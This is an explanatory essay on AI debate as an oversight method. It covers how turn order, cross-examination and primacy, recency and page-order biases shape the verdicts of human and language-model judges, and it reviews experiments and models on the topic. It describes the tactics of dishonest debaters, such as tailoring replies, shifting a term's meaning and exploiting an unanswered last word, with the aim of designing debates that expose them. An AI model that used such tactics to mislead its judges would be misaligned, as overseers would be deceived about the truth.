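Suppose each debater has one turn and the honest side goes second. Bob says the vase had an old crack in the front and quotes the repair bill. Alice looks up the stock number and tells the judge that the bill is for another vase. Without seeing Bob's argument, she would have had no reason to mention that bill out of forty documents. The judge now only needs to know whether two stock numbers match, rather than weigh one whole case against another.

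A more careful Bob would expect this and might say only that the vase was old and that sellers often miss cracks. That would give Alice little to refute, but it would also give the judge little reason to believe him. Expecting a reply can therefore restrain a liar even when the reply itself adds nothing.

If the honest side goes first, Alice opens with the photograph. Bob can see that claiming a crack in the front won't help him, so he never mentions the bill. He says that the photograph shows only the front and that the crack was at the back. This fits everything the judge has seen, and it works because Alice didn't quote the collection note and has no turn left to do so. If she had opened with the note, Bob could have claimed that the courier writes the same words on every form without looking.

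With three rounds, Alice could quote the note in her second turn, and Bob would have to say the crack was too fine for anyone to see. His story gets less plausible each time, and a judge who compares his turns will notice the change. But he still has the last word, and a judge who mostly remembers the latest exchange may not compare them.

In a debate with three simultaneous rounds, Bob opens with the repair bill while Alice opens with the photograph. Neither has read the other's opening, but the photograph already contradicts Bob's story, because he had to commit to it before he knew what the evidence would be. This was partly luck. If he had opened with a crack at the back, the photograph would not have shown it, and the two openings would have had no bearing on each other.

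In round 2 Alice points out the stock number. Bob, who has now seen the photograph, now says the crack is on the back. He told the same tailored story in round 1 when he spoke second, but here it comes a round later and conflicts with his opening. In round 3 Alice quotes the collection note, while Bob answers her point about the stock number by claiming the seller often mixed the numbers up. He can't explain the note away because he finished writing before he saw it.

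With any number of rounds, simultaneous turns also delay tailoring by one round and prevent it only in the last. This gives both sides a reason to save their best material for the end. Alice can hold back the note until it is too late for Bob to explain it away, and Bob can do the same with a lie that she could refute.

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), ten language models debated policy motions in three simultaneous rounds, so they could answer each other's rebuttals only in their final speeches. In *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024), the second side can't read the first side's opening, so that neither side influences the other's starting position.

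### What blind openings cost

If neither side knows what the other will say, their openings may address different points. In the 2026 experiments by Carro, Mester and colleagues, each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The turns were simultaneous, so debaters wrote up to 200 of the 600 words in a debate before reading anything by their opponent. Sequential turns would have reduced that to 100, because the second speaker would have read the first speaker's opening before replying.

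Simultaneous turns limit rebuttal most in a one-round debate, where neither speaker can respond to the other at all. Kenton and colleagues used debates of this kind to rate how persuasive different models were. Their ratings therefore measure how well a model makes an opening case, and skill at rebuttal would not have raised a model's rating.

### Why a sequential rule wins in Glazer and Rubinstein's model

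The examples so far show that a reply can help either side. In *Debates and Decisions*, the economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) studied a setting simple enough to count a listener's errors. They asked which rules of debate most often lead the listener to the right conclusion when there is time for only two arguments.

The right conclusion depends on five facts, called aspects. Each aspect supports one of two options, and the option with at least three aspects on its side is correct. In one example, two people argue over which of two television channels, A or B, is better. An expert has written five reports, each recommending one channel for one weekday. Both debaters have read all the reports, but the listener has read none. The debaters can't invent reports, and each can quote only those that favour their own channel.

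Before the debate, the listener adopts a persuasion rule that fixes which arguments win. There are 32 possible combinations of recommendations. Glazer and Rubinstein count a mistake for each combination in which the wrong channel wins, and half a mistake where the result comes down to an even chance. They then look for the rule with the fewest mistakes under each procedure:

| Procedure | Arguments | Fewest mistakes out of 32 |
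|---|---|---|
| One speaker | two from the same debater | 4 |
| Simultaneous | one from each debater | 5 |
| Sequential | one from each debater, the second as a reply | 3 |

With one speaker, the obvious rule is that A wins if its advocate can quote any two days. This rule makes ten mistakes, one for each way A could be better on exactly two days. A stricter rule splits the days into two groups, Monday to Wednesday and Thursday to Friday, and requires both quoted days to come from the same group. If A is better on at least three days, two of them must share a group, so A still wins whenever it should. A wins wrongly only when it is better on exactly two days and they share a group, which happens in four cases.

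For simultaneous arguments, the best rule arranges the weekdays in a circle, with Friday next to Monday. B wins if its advocate names a day next to the one A's advocate names, and otherwise A wins. Suppose A is better only on Monday and Tuesday. B's advocate should name Friday if A's advocate names Monday, and Wednesday if A's advocate names Tuesday, but has to guess which day A's advocate will name. A therefore wins half the time, although B is the better channel. The same guessing game arises in ten of the 32 cases. The wrong channel wins half the time in each, so the rule makes five mistakes on average.

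Letting B's advocate listen first doesn't reduce the number if the listener keeps the same rule. B now always wins when A has only Monday and Tuesday, which is right. But B also always wins when A has Monday, Tuesday and Thursday, which is wrong. There are five cases of each kind, so five mistakes remain, all of them at A's expense. The listener also needs a rule designed for replies, such as this one:

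| If A's advocate quotes | B's advocate wins only by quoting |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Suppose A's advocate quotes Tuesday and B's advocate can't answer with Wednesday or Friday. The listener can conclude that those days favour A as well, which makes a majority of three days, although A's advocate quoted only one. With one speaker, two quotations can establish only two days. In a simultaneous debate, B's advocate might have failed to name Wednesday or Friday because of a bad guess. The sequential rule does better because B's advocate has already heard the argument, so the listener learns more from a failure to answer it.

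Three mistakes remain. A wrongly wins if it is better only on Monday and Tuesday, or only on Wednesday and Thursday, and it wrongly loses if it is better only on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no sequential rule with these limits can make fewer mistakes.

People seem to read replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students how to answer a Tuesday report that favoured the other channel, when the Wednesday and Thursday reports both favoured their own. About 69% chose Wednesday, though the two reports were worth the same. In their account, someone who answers Tuesday with Thursday seems to admit that Wednesday's report favoured the other channel.

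### Which of the model's assumptions fit AI debate

Some of the assumptions fit AI debate well. The debaters know more than the judge, they want opposite verdicts, and the judge can read only a small part of what they know. The limit of two arguments is much tighter than in most experiments, but a long document or a difficult proof creates the same problem on a larger scale.

The model's listener is harder to match to a real judge, because the best sequential rule depends on a table that nobody would arrive at by common sense. A human or machine judge who hasn't adopted that rule may lose the benefit of the reply. Glazer and Rubinstein describe another equilibrium of the sequential debate, which they find particularly natural. Each debater quotes the first suitable day in the week, and the listener assumes that any skipped day favours the other side. The listener then makes seven mistakes,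 more than under the best rule for either of the other procedures. The best sequential rule that a listener could state in terms of two natural groups, such as cities in the Far East and cities elsewhere, also leads to seven mistakes. Requiring a single speaker to quote two items from the same group leads to only four.

The ban on lying only partly fits AI debate. Some experimenters check that quotations are genuine, but a debater can still make false claims about what the quotations mean. Removing the ban strengthens the case for replies, provided the opponent can prove a claim false. In an example from Glazer and Rubinstein, A's advocate claims that three days favour A, without quoting any reports. B's advocate wins by quoting the report for any one of those days that favours B. The listener never makes a mistake and has to check at most one report.

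As with the count of primes, this works only if the second speaker hears the claims before replying. The example is close to what proponents of AI debate have in mind, since one side makes claims that the judge can't check alone and the other shows which one is false. The example also assumes that the opponent always knows which claim is false and can prove it with a single quotation.

### Seeing the opponent's answer before choosing one's own

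In all these cases the debaters already had their sides. If they choose their own answers, the one who chooses second can respond to the other's choice before anyone has made an argument. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* has them choose simultaneously. It mentions choosing in turn as a possible extension but doesn't analyze it. Its scoring rule is still enough to work out some consequences.

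In feature debate, the answers are numbers between 0 and 1, and a debater's score is how much closer their answer is to the judge's final estimate than the opponent's answer is. In the earlier example, the debater arguing for the higher number could bring the estimate to 0.4 by arguing first or 0.7 by arguing second. When a coin flip decided the order, every answer from 0.4 to 0.7 was equally good, so seeing the opponent's answer gave a debater no advantage.

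It can matter a great deal if everyone knows that Bob will argue second. In this model, the second speaker gains the distance between the two answers, as long as both lie in the range. If Alice must answer first and says 0.4, Bob says 0.7, argues the estimate up to that number and gains 0.3. Her safest answer is 0.55, which limits his gain to 0.15. So if the truth is 0.4, she does better by moving away from it. When they answer simultaneously, Bob's best plan is to pick 0.4 or 0.7 by a coin flip. Alice then loses 0.15 on average whether she says 0.4 or 0.55, so she loses nothing extra by giving the true answer, unless Bob can predict that she will.

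If Alice sees Bob's answer instead, she can copy it. The distance is then zero, and his advantage from arguing second disappears. But neither debater has any reason to argue, because both get the same score whatever the judge concludes. Suppose Bob has said 0.6 and the truth is 0.4. Alice would lose 0.2 by giving the true answer, so she scores higher by copying him than by correcting him. A designer who looked only at win rates would think the debate was fair, even though it ended in a wrong answer.

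Irving and colleagues allow the debaters to agree, but their judge rewards whoever says the most useful true thing, so two debaters with the same answer still compete. Kenton and colleagues suggest testing a version in which both may choose the same answer, which they think might make judges more accurate. Carro, Mester and colleagues didn't want the debaters to agree, but worried that models fine-tuned to be truthful would converge on the same position and express it in different words, so they told each debater to keep to one line of reasoning that fitted its assigned side.

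Choosing second can also help the judge. In the vacation example, if the judge can correctly rank any two destinations, Bob can win by hearing Alice's suggestion and naming a better one. Alice can therefore win only by naming the best destination. If the judge's rankings are unreliable, Bob will look for an answer that is easier to defend, whether or not it is better.

Some questions make the wrong answer easier to defend. Suppose all twelve bridges in a town are safe. A debater who says so may have to show that each one is safe, while the opponent can say that at least one is unsafe and avoid mentioning any that are sound. If there isn't time to go through all twelve, a judge who expects a few bad bridges will side with the opponent. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* calls such questions unfair. A debater who sees the answer "all safe" can take the easier side, but hiding the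 answers doesn't solve the problem, because both debaters could independently pick the easier side and leave nobody defending the truth.

When there are only two answers and the debaters must disagree, the debater that chooses first has an advantage because the opponent must take the other answer. In the sequential debates of Carro and colleagues, the model that chose first read a description of the judge before choosing. The models tended to pick the side that such a judge would favour over the one they had supported when asked earlier. The model that chose first also had to speak first, which put it at a disadvantage in the argument. To measure the effect of speaking order, an experimenter has to separate it from the effect of choosing first, for example by having every model argue each side both as first and as second speaker.

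### Simultaneous turns and cross-examination

*Writeup*, a 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on debates between people at OpenAI, explains why the team chose simultaneous turns. The debaters argued about physics puzzles in front of judges who couldn't solve them. In the early debates, the two sides alternated, making short free-text statements. Dishonest debaters often ignored questions or pretended not to understand them.

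The team worried that moving first or last might give a debater an advantage, and had also noticed that one debater could control how the judge approached the question. A dishonest debater would break the problem down misleadingly and then make claims that were individually true. The debate seemed to go worse when the honest debater could only attack that argument than when the honest side presented its own case.

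Under the new rules, both debaters write an argument simultaneously, then simultaneously write objections to each other's argument. Each may concede or challenge the objections it receives, and one challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. Neither side has to open alone, but the debaters still engage with each other because they read each other's argument before writing objections. The dispute narrows from round to round, as it would in a sequential debate.

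Simultaneous turns didn't stop dishonest debaters from changing what their words meant. In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater meant the ice alone when challenged on the increase, and the ice and air together when challenged on the spill.

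A dishonest debater can tailor its reply to an objection by changing only the definition of a term. Writing objections simultaneously can't prevent this, because the debater still reads the objection before the next round and can then choose the convenient meaning. Barnes and colleagues therefore added cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent as it was when it wrote the claim. The copy has no access to later turns, so it can't choose its answer to suit them.

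In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks a copy of the opponent whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copy says no, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If the copy says yes, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. The honest debater can also ask several times and show the judge any contradiction between the answers. The opponent has to say what it meant before seeing the attack, so the honest debater can fit the attack to the answer.

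Barnes later told Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, that questioning saved copies forces a debater to keep a consistent story and made the team's method seem much more promising. Questioning copies suits AI systems because nobody can save a copy of a person. For human debaters, the team suggested rewinding the debate, or keeping a partner outside the room who would answer from what the debater had written so far. The team also expected the rule might make training unstable. It rewards a debater for answers that its own copies can predict but the opponent can't, and the team thought the resulting game has no equilibrium.

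Cross-examination works best if the debater has made a claim before seeing the evidence. In the simultaneous version of the vase dispute, Alice could ask a copy of Bob from round 1 whether the crack in the front was the only one. If he said yes, he could no longer claim that the crack was in the back after seeing her photograph. If Bob had spoken second in a sequential debate, his first claim would already have accounted for the photograph, and Alice would have had no earlier claim to ask about.

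## How first position, last position and page order sway judges

A debater can gain an advantage from where their turns appear in the transcript, even when both sides argue equally well. The theorems assume a judge who ignores position, but position often influences real judges.

### First impressions, fresh impressions and unanswered claims

People sometimes give extra weight to what they learned first, which psychologists call a primacy effect, or to what they learned last, a recency effect. With either effect, presenting the same material in a different order can change the verdict.

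The last word in a sequential debate can also sway a judge who has neither bias. In the library example, Bob ended by falsely claiming that the library had withdrawn its notice. A judge who remembers every turn and weighs them equally will still see that Bob challenged Alice's evidence and that nobody challenged his final claim, so siding with Bob may be reasonable.

An order effect can come from strategy alone. *The order of presentation in trials* (D'Agostino and Seidmann, 2022) analyzes a courtroom where both litigants can call the same witnesses, who can't lie. A litigant may prefer to present second but never prefers to present first. The judge sometimes benefits when a particular litigant presents first, but only if both litigants would rather present second.

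Suppose the second speaker wins 60% of sequential debates. An experimenter can look for the cause by changing one feature at a time and seeing whether the verdicts move:

| Change | If the judge favours what came first | If the judge favours what came last | If the last claim wins because nobody answered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two opening turns on the page | verdicts change | no change | no change |
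| Swap the two final turns on the page | no change | verdicts change | no change |
| Add a neutral passage after the final turn | no change | the last speaker's advantage shrinks | no change |
| Ban new claims in the final turn | no change | the last speaker keeps the advantage | the last speaker's advantage shrinks |

The swaps are possible only if the debaters wrote that round simultaneously, so the experimenter would need some simultaneous debates as well. The neutral passage could restate the question and the two answers. The ban on new claims works in either format, though someone has to decide what counts as new.

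Primacy and recency can also cancel out. If Alice and Bob alternate for the same number of turns and Alice starts, Bob has the last turn, so a judge with both biases may appear to have neither. A debate that runs Alice, Bob, Alice gives Alice both advantages. Spottswood (2015) points out in *Ordering Proof* that prosecutors in American trials have both advantages because they speak first and last.

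### How timing affects human judges

Miller and Campbell (1959) ran the best-known experiment on when each effect appears. According to LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*, they edited the transcript of a lawsuit over a defective vaporizer so that all the plaintiff's material was in one block and all the defendant's was in another. They varied which block came first, whether people got the second block immediately or a week later, and whether they gave their opinion immediately after that or waited another week.

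| | Opinion straight after the second block | Opinion a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Both blocks in one sitting | no clear advantage | first side has the advantage |
| A week between the blocks | second side has the advantage | no clear advantage |

They tested a memory-based explanation, in which the first message interferes with taking in the second when the two are read back to back, but has faded by the time people read the second if a week passes between them. In the encyclopedia article *Primacy/Recency Effects*, Smith reports that the evidence only partly supported this explanation, and that what people remembered was a poor guide to what had persuaded them.

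A judge who reads a whole debate transcript and votes immediately matches the top left cell, where neither side had a clear advantage. A judge who reads each round as it arrives and waits for the next is closer to the bottom left cell, where the latest material counted for more. The waits in a debate are usually much shorter than a week, so the effect may be much smaller too.

A recency effect can also arise without forgetting if the judge updates their opinion after every turn. Say a judge starts undecided, with confidence 0.5 that Alice is right, and each argument moves that confidence 40% of the way towards the side it supports. If Alice speaks first, confidence rises to 0.7 and then falls to 0.42 when Bob replies. If Bob speaks first, it falls to 0.3 and then rises to 0.58 when Alice replies. The arguments are equally strong, but the judge ends up favouring the second speaker in both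 orders.

The same model produces primacy if the judge's first impression makes the next argument less convincing. If Alice speaks first and the second argument moves the judge only 20% of the way, she ends at 0.56. Primacy and recency balance when the second argument moves the judge about 29% of the way. Small differences in how firmly judges hold their first impressions could therefore reverse the result, which may be one reason experiments on order disagree so much.

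Qiao and Lagnado, psychologists at University College London, tested whether how often people state their opinion affects their judgement. In the first of their 2025 studies, 159 people judged a legal case. The order of the evidence made no difference to those who gave one judgement after hearing it all, but those who gave a judgement after each piece put more weight on what came last.

This complicates Irving and colleagues' proposed check of asking for the judge's opinion during the debate. If the judge still switches between sides near the end, the debate may have stopped too early, but the repeated questions may also have made the judge overreact to the latest turn. An experimenter could avoid the effect of repeated questions by stopping different judges at different points and asking each only once.

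Engel, Timme and Glöckner (2020) consistently found a recency effect in criminal verdicts. Asking participants halfway through which way they leaned didn't change the effect, so frequent questions are probably not the only cause of recency. Stetson University's *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022) calls the study's conclusions surprising, because people who teach trial lawyers expect jurors to adopt the story from the opening statement and fit later facts into it.

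### What mock trials found

In a trial, as in a debate, two parties try to persuade someone who knows less than they do. Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli (1972) had two actors argue the prosecution and the defence aloud. People found the last arguments the most convincing, according to a review in Crimiscope, a criminology bulletin from the University of Lausanne. Thibaut and Walker later claimed that recency effects pervade criminal trials.

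Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, objected that the earlier experiments hadn't reproduced courtroom procedure well enough. Pennington kept the structure of a criminal trial, varied the order of the witnesses and their testimony, and found the opposite effect, an advantage for what came first. This seriously challenges the 1972 result, but it doesn't show which detail of the procedure made the difference.

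Later studies have found effects in both directions. Spottswood cites one that changed the opening statements but kept the evidence the same and found a primacy effect. Another found a recency effect, partly because the mock jurors remembered the later evidence better. *The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts* (2021) describes experiments in which people read about a homicide trial with two strong and two weak pieces of evidence. They showed a recency effect when the last piece was strong. If debate judges respond the same way, a debater gains most by saving the best argument for the end, which simultaneous turns already encourage.

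Spottswood expects primacy in most real trials, because jurors form a theory early and then look for evidence that confirms it. He expects recency when the evidence is long and difficult and the decision comes immediately. Smith reports a similar pattern from persuasion research, where people who are able and motivated to think a message through tend towards primacy and others towards recency. Debate is meant for questions that the judge finds hard, so recency seems the more likely danger on both accounts. However, human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* leaned towards the first speaker.

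Speaking last can even hurt the speaker. Spottswood cites work by Englich and colleagues on sentencing, where the prosecutor names a sentence before the defence does. The defence then tends to ask for a sentence closer to the prosecutor's than it otherwise would, and Englich and colleagues suggest letting the defence go first. A debater who answers an argument on the opponent's terms could weaken their own case in the same way. This would be an effect of writing order, since the second debater would have written something different without seeing the first turn.

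Spottswood proposes weakening first impressions by opening trials with a neutral statement of the dispute, written by someone other than the parties. A debate can easily do the same by explaining the question and both answers before either side argues. Spottswood also accepts that the tactical benefit of hearing the other side first might offset primacy in some cases, but calls this speculative.

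### Concluding side, answer list and labels

A language-model judge has the whole transcript in its prompt, so forgetting over a week can't explain its biases. Its decisions can still depend on where text appears in the prompt.

Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges of debates between people on debate.org. Pro argued for a claim and Con argued against it, in three to five rounds of alternating turns. The website's users had voted on who made the more convincing arguments. GPT-3.5 agreed with the vote about 82% of the time and GPT-4 about 86%.

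A rule that named the last speaker as the winner agreed with the vote 68% of the time. The human audience might have had a recency bias, or final arguments might be persuasive when the opponent can't answer them. The result might also reflect who chose to debate, since one person usually posted a challenge for another to accept, and people may have accepted the challenges they expected to win.

To measure the models' own bias, Liu and colleagues picked 1,300 debates in which each side spoke last equally often and won the vote equally often in either position. A judge that agreed with the audience would then choose Pro about half the time, whoever spoke last. With the sides labelled A and B, the models chose Pro this often:

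| Judge | Pro spoke last | Con spoke last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61% | 33% | 27 points |
| GPT-4 | 55% | 45% | 10 points |

Both models favoured whoever spoke last, though GPT-4's bias was much smaller. The comparison uses the audience's votes as the standard. If the audience also favoured the last speaker, an unbiased judge would have chosen the last speaker less than half the time in this sample, so the models' bias would be larger than it appears in the table.

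The comparison can't separate the effect of speaking most recently from that of going unanswered, because both always applied to the last speaker. The debates in which Pro spoke last also differed from those in which Con did. GPT-4 showed the same tendency in 52 much longer spoken debates, which had the same limitation.

Liu and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to pick whichever side was listed second when the end of the prompt asked them to name the winner. Compared with listing the sides in random order, always listing Pro first changed 54 of GPT-4's verdicts from Pro to Con and 6 from Con to Pro. For GPT-3.5, the numbers were 86 and 25. The transcripts were identical, so designers need to balance the order of the answer options as well as the order of the arguments.

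Both models were also biased toward B over A as the winner's label, and toward −1 over 1. GPT-3.5 showed little bias between M and N, which suggests that the bias comes from labels people often use for ranking. If the second speaker is always "Debater B", a bias toward the letter B will look like a recency effect.

Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before the verdict may not correct position bias. In a pilot test, GPT-3.5 shifted towards Pro when it had to write an analysis first. This made the verdicts look more balanced, because the judge had been leaning towards Con, the second answer listed. But Liu and colleagues suspect that the analysis introduced a new bias that happened to offset the old one.

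### Page order with the arguments held fixed

Khan and colleagues could test page order more directly, because they had judgements of the same simultaneous debates in both orders. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest bias. In debates, GPT-4-Turbo's bias was about as small as human judges'. Page order affected people more when they had no arguments to read and could only guess between two answers, so reading a debate may make them rely less on position.

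Khan and colleagues expected a model to be unsure of a verdict that it reversed after a swap. GPT-4-Turbo was less confident on average in such cases, but in 25% of them it was still over 98% confident. A designer therefore can't find all the affected debates just by looking for low confidence. GPT-4-Base, a version without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, was so biased that it always chose answer A.

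These judges are all old models now, as is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which favoured the second speaker in Carro and colleagues' sequential debates. Liu and colleagues warn that later models may not share the biases they found, so a designer has to measure the biases of the judge that will be used.

### Showing the same turns in both orders

With simultaneous debates, measuring and correcting a page-order bias takes three steps:

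1. Show the judge the transcript with Alice's turn above Bob's in every round.
2. Show a fresh copy of the judge the same transcript with Bob's turn above Alice's in every round.
3. Give each debater the average of the two results.

The rounds stay in their original order, so each reply still comes after the claim it answers. In a mixed format, only turns within the simultaneous rounds can change places. The labels and the listed answers should change places along with the turns, so that the average also removes biases from label and answer order. A person can't read the debate a second time as if it were new, so human experiments need different judges for the two orders.

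Swapping the order of the debaters' turns separately in each round shows more precisely where position matters. Three rounds allow eight page layouts to compare. If verdicts change when only the opening turns are swapped, the judge is reacting to what came first, and if they change when only the final turns are swapped, to what came last. Neither debater can answer the other's final turn in any layout, so an unanswered final turn can't explain the difference.

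A sequential transcript allows none of this, because a swap would put replies above the claims they answer.

### When randomising is enough

Khan and colleagues recommend judging every transcript in both orders. Kenton and colleagues tried this and found no significant change in average accuracy and only a small reduction in variance. They conclude that it is enough to put the correct answer first or second at random. Yet their judges often had a position bias, which was stronger in debates than in the other methods they tested.

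An example helps reconcile these findings. Suppose a judge reads 100 debates. It gets 60 right and 20 wrong regardless of the order of the answers, and in the remaining 20 it picks whichever answer comes first.

| How the designer sets the page order | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answer always first | 80% |
| Correct answer always second | 60% |
| Random order | 70% on average, usually between 66% and 74% |
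| Both orders, averaged | 70% |

Randomizing the order gives the same average accuracy as using both orders, however large the position bias is. Kenton and colleagues' result is therefore what we should expect even from a strongly biased judge, so it doesn't show that page order is harmless. Khan and colleagues told Kenton and colleagues privately that when they used a single order, they always put the correct answer first. In that arrangement, position bias directly changes the measured accuracy, and swapping makes a large difference.

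When they used both orders, Khan and colleagues showed the same debate again with the order reversed, while Kenton and colleagues generated a new debate for the reversed order. Generating a new debate mixes the effect of position with the ordinary variation between debates, so it isn't a direct test of swapping the order.

Randomising the page order is enough for a designer who only wants the average accuracy over many debates. A designer who needs to rely on a particular verdict should have the debate judged in both orders. In the example, page order alone decides the verdict in 20 debates, and with random order those verdicts look like any others. Using both orders identifies those debates as ties. It doesn't show which answer is right, but the designer can then send them to a better judge or continue them for another round.

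Reading every debate twice doubles the judge's work, though the debaters don't have to write anything new. A designer could instead start by swapping the order in a sample of debates. If almost no verdicts change, random order will probably be enough for the rest.

### A design that separates writing order from reading order

Researchers can measure the effect of page order alone by running simultaneous debates and swapping the order of the arguments on the page. They can then estimate the effect of writing order by subtracting the page-order effect from the second speaker's advantage in sequential debates.

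For each question, the experimenter runs one simultaneous debate and shows it to the judge in both page orders. The experimenter also runs two sequential debates, one in which the honest debater speaks first and one in which the honest debater speaks second. The same models, judge, number of rounds and word limits apply throughout. This gives four accuracy figures:

- *S*₁: simultaneous, honest debater first on the page
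- *S*₂: simultaneous, honest debater second on the page
- *Q*₁: sequential, honest debater speaks first
- *Q*₂: sequential, honest debater speaks second

The debater in second place wins when the judge is right and the honest debater is second, or when the judge is wrong and the honest debater is first. In the simultaneous debates, the win rate for second place is therefore

(*S*₂ + 1 − *S*₁) / 2 = 1/2 + (*S*₂ − *S*₁) / 2.

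The last term is the effect of page order. The same formula with *Q* in place of *S* gives the combined effect of page order and writing order, so:

page effect = (*S*₂ − *S*₁) / 2

writing effect = (*Q*₂ − *Q*₁) / 2 − (*S*₂ − *S*₁) / 2

Here are some invented results for 500 questions:

| Format | Accuracy, honest debater first | Accuracy, honest debater second | Average accuracy | Win rate for second place |
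|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 68% | 76% | 72% | 54% |
| Sequential | 62% | 82% | 72% | 60% |

The page effect is (76 − 68) / 2 = 4 percentage points. The combined effect is (82 − 62) / 2 = 10 points, which leaves 6 points for writing order. A researcher who looked only at the second speaker's 60% win rate would attribute all 10 points to the extra reply and the last word.

Compared with simultaneous turns, speaking second helps the honest debater by 6 points and speaking first hurts them by 6 points. These effects cancel when the honest debater speaks first half the time, so average accuracy is the same in both formats. An experiment can therefore find no difference even though speaking order changes many verdicts.

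The estimate also needs many debates, because it combines four uncertain figures. If we treat the four groups as independent, the writing effect has a standard error of about 2 points with 500 questions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 10. With 100 questions, the interval would run from about −3 to 15, so the researcher couldn't rule out that writing order has no effect.

A mixed format can show how many of the 6 points come from the earlier replies and how many from the last word. The debaters take turns in the first two rounds and write the third simultaneously. The second speaker can still tailor their first two turns to what the opponent has just said, but both final turns go unanswered. If second place wins 57% of these debates, 3 points come from the earlier replies (57 − 54), and the other 3 come from being the only debater whose final turn goes unanswered (60 −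 57).

All these subtractions assume that page order matters equally in every format. It might matter less in sequential debates if direct rebuttals leave the judge with fewer close calls. Subtracting the full 4 points would then understate the writing effect. As a partial check, the experimenter can add the same neutral passage after the final turn in both formats. If this reduces the advantage of appearing second by about the same amount in each, the recency effect, at least, is probably similar in both.

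## What experiments with human judges show about speaking order

In each of the five main studies with human judges, researchers counted how often people picked the right answer after reading a debate. Two studies used simultaneous turns throughout, and one used a mixed format. Another presented its turns as alternating, although its debaters never saw each other's words. The description of the fifth study's procedure fits either format. None of the five reports assigning debates to a format at random, so most of their evidence about speaking order is indirect.

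### Blind openings, then turns in rotation

In the study by Michael and colleagues, the debaters wrote only their openings at the same time. In later rounds, debater B could read A's new turn before writing. The researchers assigned the answers to A and B at random, so the honest debater could be either. Carro and colleagues mistake this format in their 2026 paper when they cite the study, alongside Khan and colleagues, as a precedent for debates in which both sides write at the same time in every round.

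Michael and colleagues used blind openings so that neither debater could frame the dispute by writing first, and so that the dishonest debater had to come up with a story without seeing the honest debater's argument. They then switched to alternating turns to keep the debate on one thread and make it easier for the judge to follow. They settled on this arrangement during pilot experiments, and don't support it with accuracy figures for the alternatives.

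The debaters were people, and only they could read the science-fiction story behind each question. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates. For comparison, the team ran 96 sessions of "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. Judges were right in 74% of those sessions, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04).

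The team also looked for the causes of the about 24 wrong verdicts. In a quarter of these debates, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater had answered the other. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and stopped at once, so the losing debater couldn't respond to whatever had changed the judge's mind. So a third of the errors followed claims that nobody had a chance to answer. The tally covers only wrong verdicts, so it doesn't measure how much stopping early raised the risk of error. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for at least one more round in both situations.

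Honest debaters also didn't make full use of the turns they had, and an extra reply helps little if a debater doesn't use it to answer the opponent. In 46% of the wrongly judged debates, they failed to present important evidence when they needed it, and in 21% they didn't respond to the opponent. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges rated its engagement with the opponent's arguments at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for people. Judges' accuracy was 78% with GPT-4 debaters and 80% with a GPT-4 consultant.

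Michael and colleagues recount that Parrish and colleagues (2022) had earlier tested one- and two-turn debates on questions from the same collection and found no significant improvement in accuracy. One possible explanation is that the debates allowed at most one refutation. But the judges could also skim the story for 90 seconds, and may have relied on their own reading instead of the debaters.

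### Simultaneous turns throughout

Khan and colleagues had two language models debate questions from the same collection of stories over three rounds, with both models writing at the same time in each round. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help.

Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept 21 as judges, based on how much they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. In an earlier study, people who had read the stories scored 89%. Khan and colleagues expect the ceiling on their own questions to be somewhat higher because they removed ambiguous ones, but an experiment on these questions would still leave little room for another format to do better.

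Carro and colleagues also used three simultaneous rounds in their 2026 study. They made a second version of each debate with the arguments in every round swapped. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, argued about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. Each participant judged one debate.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. The starting figure is low partly because the team balanced its sample so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Consultancy didn't help; accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. When the final question was about a related claim instead of the one debated, accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not significantly better than guessing.

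### A study that fits either description

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), two copies of GPT-4o argued over whether statements about COVID-19 were true. The 68 human judges had strong prior beliefs, half in line with the scientific consensus and half sceptical of it. Over 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, and both groups improved by about 7 points. Over 448 consultancies, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

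According to the protocol description, the debaters argued "simultaneously" but also followed "strict turn-taking", with debater A first, then debater B, then the judge. The debaters may have written without seeing each other's turns for that round, with A's text displayed first, or B may have read A's turn before replying. In either case, the judge could question either debater after each round, which may have made up for some missing replies. The study is good evidence that debate can help people who already hold firm views, but it isn't evidence for or against either format.

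### Does the first speaker have an advantage?

The most direct evidence from human judges about speaking order comes from *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, which mainly tested whether rhetorical tricks sway judges. A team at Brown University had language models debate who was guilty in four short detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each of the 369 participants read one debate, without the story, and earned a small bonus for picking the right side.

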